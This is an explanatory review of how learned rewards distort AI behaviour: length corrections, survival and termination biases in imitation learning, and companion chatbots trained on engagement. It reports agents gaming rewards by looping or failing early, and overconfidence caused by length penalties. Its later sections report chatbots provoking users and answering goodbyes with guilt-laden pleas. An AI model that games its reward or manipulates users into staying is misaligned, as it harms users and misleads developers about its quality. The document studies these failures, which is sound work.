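Rewarding length also promotes traits that tend to accompany it. If the starting model's longer replies are less confident, the length reward holds confidence down, and removing the reward lets confidence rise. If the longer replies are also better, removing the reward lowers quality.

The proof compares four starting models that differ only in these correlations. In the version below, β is 1 and the correlation between length and confidence is either zero or negative, to match the hedging example.

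| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same audit set, reward model and correction, so every score based on them is also the same. The rows differ in their starting model, and the audit set contains no information about it.

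The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. It also depends on the audit set being different from the starting model's own replies. A developer who audits the starting model's replies and knows β can use the formula for the best policy to reweight them and estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors replies that the starting model rarely writes.

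A second theorem states that measuring true quality and every irrelevant feature in the replies of both trained policies is sufficient to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by changes in quality and those features. In practice, nobody has a perfect measure of quality or a complete list of irrelevant features. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a developer can at most show that no substitution occurred among the features measured.

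### Two published corrections under best-of-N

The researchers also re-tested two existing corrections on the five reward models from *One Bias After Another*. Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration subtracts an estimated length curve from the scores, and probe nulling removes a length direction from the reward model's internal representation. For each prompt, the reward models chose among 64 replies written by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

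Calibration succeeded on the measure it was designed to improve. Across all replies to the AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only replies to the same prompt, and among those the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

An invented example shows how both can happen. A reward model gives two replies to a simple question, 100 and 200 tokens long, scores of 0.0 and 0.1. It gives two replies to a harder question, 300 and 400 tokens long, scores of 0.8 and 0.9. A straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.34 per 100 tokens, mostly because the replies to the harder question are both longer and higher-scoring. Subtracting that line removes the overall correlation between length and score, but the longer reply to each question, which used to score 0.1 above the shorter one, now scores 0.24 below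 it.

The next table gives the average correlation within a prompt. The last two columns show how often, adjusted for length, a judge preferred the reply picked after the correction over the one picked before it.

| Reward model | Original correlation | After calibration | After nulling | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, nulling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
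| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, all four newer reward models favored shorter replies to the same prompt. But on grade-school mathematics problems, calibration left all five models favoring longer solutions, possibly because harder problems draw longer solutions that score lower, which reverses the slope of the estimated curve. Average accuracy on these problems was 62.1% without a correction, 61.2% with calibration and 62.8% with nulling. The largest drop in accuracy was 3.6 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B with calibration.

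These results show that a correlation across all prompts is a poor check on a correction that will be applied within prompts. They are weaker evidence that calibration harms quality, because all its win rates were within two points of 50%. The researchers also applied the full correction without tuning it for each reward model, although Huang and colleagues allow for a partial one. Nulling had an advantage in this test because its length direction came from long and short replies to the same prompt, and three of the five researchers had helped to develop nulling. Even so, it produced the worst win rate in the table, 46.2%.

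The re-test did not measure confidence or any other side effect. Where quality fell, the cause could therefore be either substitution or overcorrection.

### Thirty methods without the necessary measurements

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward model biases, including most of the length corrections in the previous section. None reported enough information to show a clean success.

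In five of the works, quality fell in at least one setting, though for calibration and nulling this evidence comes from the re-test. Another of the five, the length term that Park and colleagues added to DPO, lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45% in one of their experiments on summarizing Reddit posts. They described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Each setting had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could also have contributed to the drop.

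Twelve works reported better results from the corrected policy but did not adequately check for side effects. They include ODIN, Zhao and colleagues' fitted length curve, and Kim and colleagues' rewritten comparisons. A few tracked length or refusals, but none of the 30 works measured the trained policy's confidence. The remaining thirteen either did not measure how the correction affected the policy's quality or did not separate that effect from those of other changes.

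The review does not show that most corrections fail. The twelve works with better results may well include clean successes, but their published measurements cannot rule out a problem like the one in the TriviaQA test.

### How far the training result reaches

The training experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. A larger model might answer more reliably or find better ways to shorten a reply than dropping its hedges. The 256-token limit also left little room for replies to grow, which is what a length penalty is supposed to prevent.

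The strength of the penalty matters even more. Without a penalty, training lengthened replies only from an average of 192 tokens to 204. At λ = 4, they averaged 188 tokens, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to be conclusive with four seeds. The clear damage appeared at λ = 8, when replies were 11% shorter than before training. The experiment therefore shows that pushing replies well below their original length can be harmful, but not that every penalty that stops them from growing is harmful.

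TriviaQA is also a narrow measure of quality. The policy learned from general requests, but the researchers did not report whether its answers to such requests became more or less helpful. They also did not measure refusals. They think an increase in refusals is an unlikely explanation because the grader compares answers with a reference, but a refusal would fail that comparison too.

At λ = 8, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.43, but the calibration error was 0.41. The error cannot be smaller than that gap if both cover the same answers, so it is worth checking whether some answers counted towards accuracy only, perhaps because they lacked a readable probability. If those answers were all marked wrong, they would explain only about two points of the 15-point drop.

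Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, did not change significantly. When a user questioned a correct answer, the model abandoned it 58%, 65% and 60% of the time at the three penalty strengths. In a separate analysis of 14,375 replies to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault, Lamparth and colleagues found that replies endorsing the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. This gave some reason to expect a change in sycophancy, since a length penalty could favor such replies.

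Other experiments suggest that the side effects vary. Miao and colleagues reported in 2025 that policies trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, and identified excessively cautious refusals as the remaining problem. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a Qwen3 reasoning model that was trained with length penalties, showed no sign of collapse, and maintained its accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. This is evidence against a general loss of ability, but a mathematics test could easily fail to detect a loss of factual accuracy, as MMLU did in the experiment with Llama.

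### The checks that Lamparth and colleagues ask for

Their recommendations move the main test from stored replies to the replies that a corrected reward produces:

- Use the corrected reward in best-of-N or a short training run, and compare the results with those from the original reward, using an independent measure of quality.
- Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting replies, including features that the correction did not target.
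- Report how widely the scores are spread before and after the correction, since ranking accuracy does not reveal a change in their size.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.

If quality does not improve, they also recommend testing partial corrections. For methods that choose among replies to one prompt, developers should report the correlation within prompts as well as across them. Developers should also fit a length correction separately on human and judge-model preferences to see whether the outcome changes.

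## Robots, games and the undetermined constant: when more steps pay

Conversations vary in length, and so do the episodes in which a robot or a game-playing agent learns. An episode may end when the robot falls over or the player loses the last life. Research on these simpler tasks shows how a reward learned from preference comparisons can give longer episodes a higher total reward, even if nobody prefers them.

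In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes. Their robot tasks normally stopped when a measurement left its permitted range, for example because the robot had fallen. They replaced this stopping rule with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or finished a game, so one game ran into the next.

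Christiano and colleagues wanted human feedback to be the agent's only guidance, but the way episodes end can also reveal information about the task. If an episode stops whenever the robot falls, an agent that earns any positive reward per step will learn to stay upright, whatever people thought of the clips they compared.

The documentation for imitation, an open-source library for this kind of training, gives two extreme examples. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, the agent drives a car up a hill, and the episode ends at the top. A learned reward only needs the right sign for the agent to solve either task. The agent learns to keep the pole up if the reward is any positive constant, and to reach the hilltop quickly if it is any negative constant.

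### Why equal-length comparisons leave a constant open

Comparisons between clips of the same length do not determine that sign. For clips, Christiano and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the sum of the rewards in each:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic[ sum of rewards in A − sum of rewards in B ]

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, examine what happens when a constant c is added to the reward for every step. If A has m steps and B has n, the difference inside the brackets becomes:

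(sum A + m·c) − (sum B + n·c) = sum A − sum B + (m − n)·c

When the clips are equally long, m − n is zero and the constant cancels, so every value of c fits the data equally well. This does no harm if all episodes also have the same length, because the constant raises every total by the same amount. If episodes can end at different times, it raises the totals of longer ones by more. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid in which an agent loses 1 point for each step it takes before reaching a goal. If it gained 1 point per step instead, the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever.

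The same can happen in a conversation. Suppose the reward is −0.2 for each turn, to account for the user's time, plus 1 for solving the user's problem. An assistant that solves it in two turns gets a return of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and one that takes five turns gets 1 − 1 = 0. If we add 0.5 to the reward for every turn, the two-turn conversation returns 1.6 and the five-turn one returns 2.5, so the slower assistant now gets the higher return.

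Equal-length comparisons can't distinguish these two rewards. If two excerpts have two turns each and only one contains the solution, they score 0.6 and −0.4 under the original reward, and 1.6 and 0.6 after the shift. The gap is 1 either way, so both rewards predict that about 73% of people will choose the excerpt with the solution. But the order of the full conversations flips once c exceeds the 0.2 penalty per turn.

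In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) observed this failure in a very small test. An agent could move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps or end the episode early by entering a third. In one version every step earned 1 point, so continuing was best, and in the other every step lost 1 point, so stopping was best. The researchers trained a reward model on comparisons of equal-length segments, labeled automatically with the true reward. All the segments had the same total, so the comparisons carried no information and the reward model kept its random starting values. Across 15 runs, performance ranged from expert to no better than random, depending on those values.

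Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled their learned rewards to average zero, noting that the comparisons left the position of the rewards undetermined. This fixes the constant by convention and provides no evidence about whether ending an episode is good. That did not matter in their experiments because they had removed episode endings.

### Adding, averaging or scoring only the end

The constant changes the order of the two conversations because the return is the sum of the rewards over all turns. Developers could instead average the rewards or use only the last turn's reward. The next table applies all three methods to the example.

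| | Two turns | Five turns | Two turns, 0.5 added | Five turns, 0.5 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Last turn only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Adding 0.5 to every turn's reward raises every average by 0.5, so the shift doesn't change which average is higher. The counselling model in a later section uses an average over replies. Averaging distorts the comparison in another way, though. An extra turn raises the sum if its reward is above zero, but it raises the average only if its reward is above the average so far, and that threshold has no connection to whether the user benefits.

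Suppose the user has a second problem, which the assistant could solve in three more turns. The conversation then takes five turns and has a return of 2 − 1 = 1, compared with 0.6 for stopping after the first problem. But the average return per turn falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so an assistant trained to maximize the average would do better by leaving the second problem unsolved. Averaging can also reward padding. If an assistant's only reply scored a poor 0.2, adding three pleasantries that scored 0.8 each would raise the average to 0.65 without correcting the mistake.

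Using only the last turn's score removes both problems but ignores how long the user had to wait, so the two conversations in the table tie. An assistant trained this way would gain from ten more turns if they made success even slightly more likely. Discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor below 1 for each step of delay, would restore a preference for speed when the final score is positive. But when the final score is negative, discounting favors delay, so the constant matters again.

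### Comparisons in which one side has already stopped

Comparisons of unequal length can determine the constant c. In the example, the two-turn conversation scores 0.6 higher than the five-turn one under the original reward, which predicts that 65% of people will choose it. Under the shifted reward it scores 0.9 lower, and the prediction falls to 29%. The log-odds of choosing the shorter conversation are 0.6 − 3c, so c can be calculated from the share of people who choose it. A 65% share implies that c is 0, and an even split implies that it is 0.2.

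Knox and colleagues tested this with human judgments. They recruited people online to compare three-move clips of a delivery vehicle moving across a grid. The vehicle earned 50 points at its destination, lost 50 if it hit a sheep and lost 1 or 2 for most moves, depending on the road surface. The first 1,437 comparisons contained no clips that ended early. The researchers then collected more, including pairs in which one vehicle reached the end of its episode one or two moves before the other and stayed there for the rest of the clip. They set the reward for this final state, called an absorbing state, to zero.

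The researchers scored the policies on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is the best possible route. Under the usual assumption that people compare summed rewards, the first set of comparisons produced a policy that scored −12.7. The full data without the early-ending pairs gave the same result. When the researchers included those pairs and split the data into five or ten parts, every part was enough to train a near-optimal policy.

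A different model of human choice scored 0.999 even without the early-ending pairs. It assumes that people judge how far each move falls short of the best move available, a quantity called regret. A constant large enough to make reaching the destination a mistake would also change which moves are best. Under this model, that would change which clips people prefer, so even equal-length comparisons contain information about whether stopping is better than continuing.

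Setting the absorbing state's reward to zero assumes that people attach no value to the time after an episode ends. Knox and colleagues doubt that this always holds, since ending one task may free the agent for another. Ending a conversation also frees the user's time. Comparisons of unequal length also reflect any mistakes people make when choosing. If readers of transcripts give too little weight to the user's time, the comparisons will determine a constant that penalizes extra turns too little.

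### Positive rewards that never end, negative rewards that end too soon

Imitation learning gives clearer evidence of how much the sign of a reward can matter. In one common method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's. It gives each step a probability D of having come from the expert, and the agent earns more reward for steps with a higher D. Two formulas are in common use:

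positive version: reward = −log(1 − D)

negative version: reward = log(D)

Both rewards increase with D, so both favor expert-like steps. At D = 0.5, the first is 0.69 and the second is −0.69. Most implementations assign zero reward after an episode ends, so the agent gains by continuing under the positive reward and by stopping under the negative one. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these effects survival bias and termination bias.

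*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with an expert who takes two steps to a goal. The positive version of the reward gives about 0.30 for the first step and 0.48 for the second. An agent can also take the first step, go back for a reward near zero, and then follow the expert's route. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour returns about 1.06 and the direct route about 0.77, so the agent earns more by imitating the expert less closely.

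They also tested a classifier that had learned nothing and gave every step a D of 0.5. The task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot moves until it gets into a bad position, which ends the episode. The agent saw no demonstrations and received the same positive reward at every step, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score. The episode endings had leaked information about the task, a problem Christiano and colleagues had tried to avoid by removing such endings.

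Jena and colleagues compared several rewards on five grid tasks. In the first two, the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal or time runs out. In the other three, it can also end in failure, for example when the agent opens the wrong door or touches lava. The table gives success rates over 60 test episodes, 20 from each of three training runs.

| Reward | Reach a goal | Unlock a door, then reach a goal | Open the red door out of four | Open red, then blue | Reach a goal past lava |
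|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative constant, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With positive rewards, episodes ran to the time limit on every task because finishing would have ended the agents' reward. This happened even though the agents had expert demonstrations to learn from. Negative rewards worked perfectly when agents could finish early only by succeeding. When failure also ended the episode, some agents ended it by failing. The incentive to finish early was strong enough that a constant negative reward taught an agent to reach a goal without any demonstrations, but in the task with four doors, it led the agent to the nearest one.

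Small differences in code can determine which bias appears. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL on their two ten-step tasks. Two prolonged episodes, so they performed at expert level when continuing was best and worse than random when stopping was best. The third did the opposite. A researcher who tested only one task could easily have mistaken a bias for better learning.

### Remedies that need to know what an ending means

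To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues learn the reward for the absorbing state instead of assuming that it is zero. The classifier's training data then also includes whether the expert's episodes ended, so it can reward or penalize ending accordingly. They tested this with 600 human demonstrations on a simulated robot arm that had to finish its task quickly. With the positive reward and no special treatment of endings, the agent failed completely. With the learned absorbing-state reward, it soon imitated the demonstrators.

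The remedy works less well when episodes can end in different ways. All endings lead to the same absorbing state, so a large reward for reaching that state goes to bad endings too. In Jena and colleagues' version of the method, the agent opened the correct door out of four only 26% of the time. Conversations have the same problem, because users may leave when they have what they need or when they give up.

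Jena and colleagues propose a reward that can be positive or negative, log(D) − log(1 − D). Steps that resemble the expert's get positive reward and others get negative reward, so the agent no longer gains by going round in circles. This reward had the best or joint-best success rate on all five tasks, although with three training runs per method its smaller leads could be due to chance. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that the same formula can teach an agent to end its episodes early, because the classifier easily recognizes the agent's clumsy steps at the start of training and most rewards are then negative. Jena and colleagues' tasks all reward finishing, so they don't test whether an agent would keep going when the aim is to survive.

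Another remedy is to choose the sign of the rewards by hand. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learned rewards for flying a simulated aircraft from preference comparisons. For a landing task, they required all rewards to be negative, because an episode usually ended with a successful landing and they did not want the agent to delay it. The sign does not affect how well the rewards reproduce the preferences, as they point out, so it has to be chosen by someone who knows whether ending the episode is good.

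Fixed horizons make every episode equally long, which avoids the need for that knowledge. By default, the imitation library raises an error if a user tries to train a preference-based reward on variable-length episodes. Its documentation adds that absorbing states can correct the bias but do not remove the information leak, because all methods can then exploit the episode endings equally.

A fixed horizon does not prevent every kind of stalling. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the game of Pong. Their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

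Fixing the length is also awkward for conversations. If every simulated conversation lasts five turns, a user whose problem is solved in two must keep talking for three more, and the assistant trains on replies to messages that a real user would not have sent. A developer could instead let the user leave and assign zero reward to the remaining turns. The total reward would then be the same as in the variable-length conversation, so the constant would matter again unless the training data showed how good stopping is.

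### Three routes to more turns in conversation

In a conversation, each assistant message is one step. The user usually decides when to leave, so an assistant can change the number of turns only through what it writes. A training signal can favor more turns in three ways.

A developer might use a reward model trained on single replies to score every reply in a conversation, then add up the scores. If small talk scores 0.3 per reply, three extra turns of it add 0.9 to the total. If it scores −0.3, the assistant gains by ending the conversation sooner, perhaps before it has helped. The reward model's training data do not determine whether the score is positive or negative.

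Ordinary preference data constrain the score even less than the robot clips did. Both replies in a comparison follow the same conversation, so any part of the score that depends only on that conversation cancels, like the prompt term in DPO. A developer could add one constant to all first replies, another to all second replies and a third to every reply in conversations about travel, and the reward model would fit its comparisons equally well. A neural network is unlikely to produce such arbitrary offsets, but the comparisons don't correct any that it does produce.

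Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, suggest reading the scores as regret with the sign reversed. The best possible reply would then score 0 and every other reply would score less. A perfect conversation would total 0 whether it took two turns or five, so unnecessary turns would not raise the total and necessary ones would not lower it.

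This works only if the best available score is zero at every step, which a learned score does not guarantee. The researchers trained agents on small grids in two ways: choosing the highest-scoring move at each step, or maximizing the sum of the scores. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from the highest total score available on a loop, a path that returns to its starting point. An agent maximizing the sum did best by never finishing if that total was positive, and by finishing if it was negative. Including absorbing states in the comparisons brought the best available scores closer to zero but did not remove the bias. In conversation, an exchange of compliments that makes no progress on the user's problem is a loop, and if its replies have positive scores, the assistant can keep increasing its total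 by continuing it.

**Continuation as the target.** A developer can also train the reward model to predict whether the user will send another message, as with the companion chatbot in the next section. The score then directly favors replies that prolong the conversation, and this incentive does not depend on an undetermined constant. If 0.5 were added to every score, the reply most likely to keep the user talking would still rank first.

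Annotators may like replies that end with a friendly question. A reward model that learns this preference can lengthen conversations even if it scores each reply separately and nobody counts turns or adds up the scores.

Standard training on one reply at a time rules out summed scores as a cause of longer conversations. Knox and colleagues describe this training as setting the discount factor to zero, which means the assistant's reward for a reply does not include the scores of later replies. If a reply scoring 0.7 leads to five more turns and another scoring 0.8 ends the conversation, training favors the second. Adding a constant to every score has no effect either, because this training compares only replies to the same prompt. The constant also does not accumulate over the tokens of a reply, because the reward model gives the whole reply a single score.

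Knox and colleagues criticize this practice, used for ChatGPT and other systems, as an unexplained choice for a conversational assistant. But it protects against the undetermined constant, and developers lose that protection if they start adding up scores to teach longer-term planning.

Training on single replies does not rule out the other two causes, because a score can rank individual replies even if it predicts continuation or favors closing questions. A developer can test for each cause separately. If adding a constant to every per-turn score and retraining changes how long conversations last, summed scores are contributing. To detect a continuation target, the developer only needs to check what the labels record. To detect a preference for closing questions, the developer can score the same replies with and without them, using questions that the assistant doesn't need to ask.

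## A companion chatbot trained to keep users talking

The most direct way to train a chatbot to prolong conversations is to reward replies that get another message out of the user. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters playing friends, mentors or fictional figures, did this openly. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe the experiments in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They regard engagement as the critical property of a social chatbot, and assume that people who find its replies captivating will talk for longer and come back more often.

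### Labels from what users did next

Irvine and colleagues considered it slow and expensive to pay people to rank replies, and doubted that annotators could easily judge which reply was more engaging. They took their labels from the app's logs instead. Their dataset has 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply. For each reply, it records how many more messages the user sent, whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply, and any star rating. The researchers turned these records into three kinds of label:

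- **Continuation:** a reply counts as good if the user sent at least K more messages, and as bad otherwise.
- **Retry:** a reply counts as bad if the user asked for another version, and as good otherwise.
- **Rating:** a reply counts as good if the user gave it at least a chosen number of stars out of four.

Suppose a user leaves after the chatbot's tenth reply. With K = 1, only the tenth reply counts as bad, because the user answered all the others. With K = 2, the ninth does too. K = 2 worked better than K = 1 in the experiments, and higher values did not help further.

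These labels record behavior, and none of them is a preference comparison, because each user saw only one reply and then did something. The reward model is therefore an ordinary classifier, with no Bradley-Terry formula, and its score is an estimated probability:

R(reply) = P(good | reply, conversation so far)

The last reply gets the same label whether the user stopped out of boredom or because their bus arrived. The classifier can also improve its predictions by recognizing conversations, such as an absorbing role-play, that would have continued whatever the chatbot wrote. This does little harm here, because the app uses the scores only to rank replies to the same message.

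### Choosing one reply out of four

The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, further trained on novels and other literature. The reward models were versions of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. For each user message, the chatbot generated four candidate replies and the app sent the one with the highest score (best-of-N with N = 4).

Although Irvine and colleagues saw this work as a first step towards PPO, they did not update the chatbot itself, so users only saw replies that it might have written anyway. Choosing among 16 candidates instead of four made conversations a further 13.6% longer but took four times as much computing. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

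### How Chai measured conversation length

In the A/B tests, Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without the reward model. Most tests lasted 12 hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions by then. The main measure was:

mean conversation length = user messages / conversation sessions

A few very long conversations can dominate this average. Of the 531,044 conversations on one day in October 2022, half had ten or fewer messages, while 0.1% had more than 5,000. The researchers therefore left out every conversation of more than 100 messages.

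The cutoff can hide an increase in conversation length. Three conversations of 10, 20 and 90 messages average 40. If better replies lengthen the longest to 110 messages, the cutoff excludes it and the average falls to 15. The app also limited users without a subscription to 70 messages a day, which shortened some conversations. The limit gave Chai a commercial interest in longer conversations, because more free users would reach it and could subscribe to remove it.

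The gain in mean conversation length from continuation labels grew by about 11 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data. It reached about 50% with 24 million logged replies, partly because the researchers also gave the reward model more of the conversation. With 12 million replies, continuation labels raised the average by 50.9% and retry labels by 20.6%. Star ratings helped much less, probably because 84% of them were four stars.

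### Three targets and three outcomes

The most informative test followed new users for 30 days. One group used the chatbot without a reward model, and three groups used it with reward models that predicted different events. Retention is the share of users still using the app on day 30. All figures are changes relative to the group without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
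|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user does not ask for a retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

Rewarding continuation lengthened conversations most, as intended, but improved retention least. The retry target hardly changed conversation length and improved retention about twice as much. This 12.6-point difference in retention is about twice the combined margin of error. The combined target's lead over the retry target is within the margin of error.

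The paper's abstract reports that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, "which translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. This table does not support that link. The group with the 30.3% rise in retention had conversations only 16.8% longer, and the group with the longest conversations had the smallest rise in retention. A retry may be a better sign of a poor reply than the end of a conversation, because a user who retries is complaining about that reply, while people end conversations for many reasons.

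Irvine and colleagues report only relative retention, so a 30% improvement could mean a rise from 10% of users to 13%, or from 40% to 52%. They also did not ask users whether they enjoyed the conversations, felt better or worse afterward, or stayed longer than they meant to.

### What kind of reply gets another message

The Chai paper doesn't describe how the selected replies differed from the rejected ones. Two other studies suggest what kinds of replies a reward for continuing the conversation might favor.

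The older one is by Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*. Chatbots of that period often killed conversations with answers such as "I don't know". To discourage this, the researchers listed eight dull responses and rewarded a reply for making them unlikely as the next message:

ease of answering = −average over the dull responses of [ log P(dull response | reply) / its number of tokens ]

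The reward is 1.6 if each token of the dull responses has a probability of 0.2 after the reply, and 3.0 if that probability is 0.05. This reward had a weight of 0.25, as did a reward for not repeating oneself, and a reward for coherence had a weight of 0.5.

Two copies of the model, which had learned from film subtitles, then talked to each other and trained on the total reward. Their conversations grew from 3.40 turns to 4.48 after this training. That measure favors the new model, because a conversation counted as over when either side gave a dull response, and the training had penalized replies likely to lead to a dull response. Human judges saw little difference between single replies, preferring the new model's 40% of the time and the old model's 36%. When they compared whole five-turn conversations, they preferred the new model's 72% of the time and the old model's 12%.

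The researchers noticed that the new model tended to end its replies with a question. When asked its age, the old model answered "I'm 16", while the new one added "why are you asking?" The reward had no term for questions, but it penalized messages likely to draw the answer "I don't know what you are talking about", and a question makes that answer less likely. The researchers also fixed the number of turns in each training conversation, so the model couldn't collect more reward by prolonging it. They wrote the reward formula by hand, so this experiment provides no evidence about whether people prefer replies that end with a question. Li and colleagues wrote that the system should ideally receive rewards from people.

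The second study is closer to Chai's method. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages that Meta's BlenderBot had sent to members of the public. They trained classifiers to predict different features of the user's next message, had the chatbot write 20 candidate replies, and chose the one with the highest score. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones, and a GPT-3.5 model labeled their content. In the table, "lead" means the share of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the share they lost.

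| How the reply was chosen | Lead over usual replies | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reply | n/a | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Most probable of 20 | +3.0 | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| User will reply | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User will write 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User will write a joyful message of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

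Crowdworkers saw no improvement when the chatbot chose the replies most likely to get an answer. This method produced the most controversial replies, and Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking people is one way to make them write back. The chosen replies also asked for information more often, but most of that increase also appeared when the chatbot just sent its most probable candidate, so the continuation signal can't account for all of it. The percentages come in half-point steps, which suggests samples of about 200 replies. At that size, the rise in unfriendly replies could easily be chance, and the rise in controversial ones is statistically borderline.

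Pang and colleagues present their results partly as a response to the Chai paper. They argue that engagement signals have bad side effects that choosing a different signal can reduce. For example, predicting a joyful answer halved the share of controversial replies. They also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send, but could not train a useful classifier.

### A user signal that shortened conversations

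Signals from users can also teach a chatbot to end conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI assistant would react to a message with a heart, which happens for only about one message in 1,000. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on this score together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

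| Weight on the heart reward | Heart reactions | Messages containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often give a heart as a conversation closes, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. One answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. Average reply length changed by no more than 2%, so the training changed how the assistant handled the conversation rather than how much it wrote. Han and colleagues did not report the number of turns, but training on hearts gave the assistant an incentive to end conversations, the opposite of Chai's.

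A signal can affect turn count through its timing alone. The heart reward favored goodbyes because of when people give hearts, even though users who gave hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week.

### Better company or a harder exit

People who enjoy a story want it to go on, so longer conversations with a companion chatbot may well be a sign of a better chatbot. The best evidence for this in the Chai experiments is that retention rose under all three targets, since users who felt trapped or annoyed could have stayed away the next day.

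But people also return to things they would rather use less, and retention doesn't distinguish these from things they are glad to use. Chai's own researchers later conceded part of this point in *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), writing that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". They also measured the average time each visitor spent on the app, which has the same weakness.

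In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in six apps, including Chai, exchange four pairs of messages and then say goodbye. The apps answered 37% of the 1,200 goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. These replies resemble the closing hooks in ChatGPT discussed in the next section.

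In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative answers to a user's goodbye raised activity after that goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the effect. The same answers made people more inclined to stop using the app. This is one way a chatbot could lengthen conversations without improving retention much, though nobody has shown that it happened in Chai's test.

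Continuation labels would reward this behavior. Suppose a user says goodnight, the chatbot begs them not to go, and the user replies in irritation that they have work in the morning. The plea is labeled a good reply if K = 1, or if K = 2 and the user has to repeat this in a second message. The audit doesn't show that training on such labels caused the pleas, since a developer's instructions or fiction in the training data could also produce them.

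Asking questions may also be less effective at bringing people back than at getting one more message. *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared 53 pairs of role-playing models in which one model had kept more of its new users than the other on at least six days out of seven. Reply length was the feature most strongly associated with retention. Proactivity, which included asking about the user's preferences and steering the conversation, was not significantly associated with it. These are correlations between models that differed in many ways, but they suggest that in role-play, reply length and retention can rise together without more questions.

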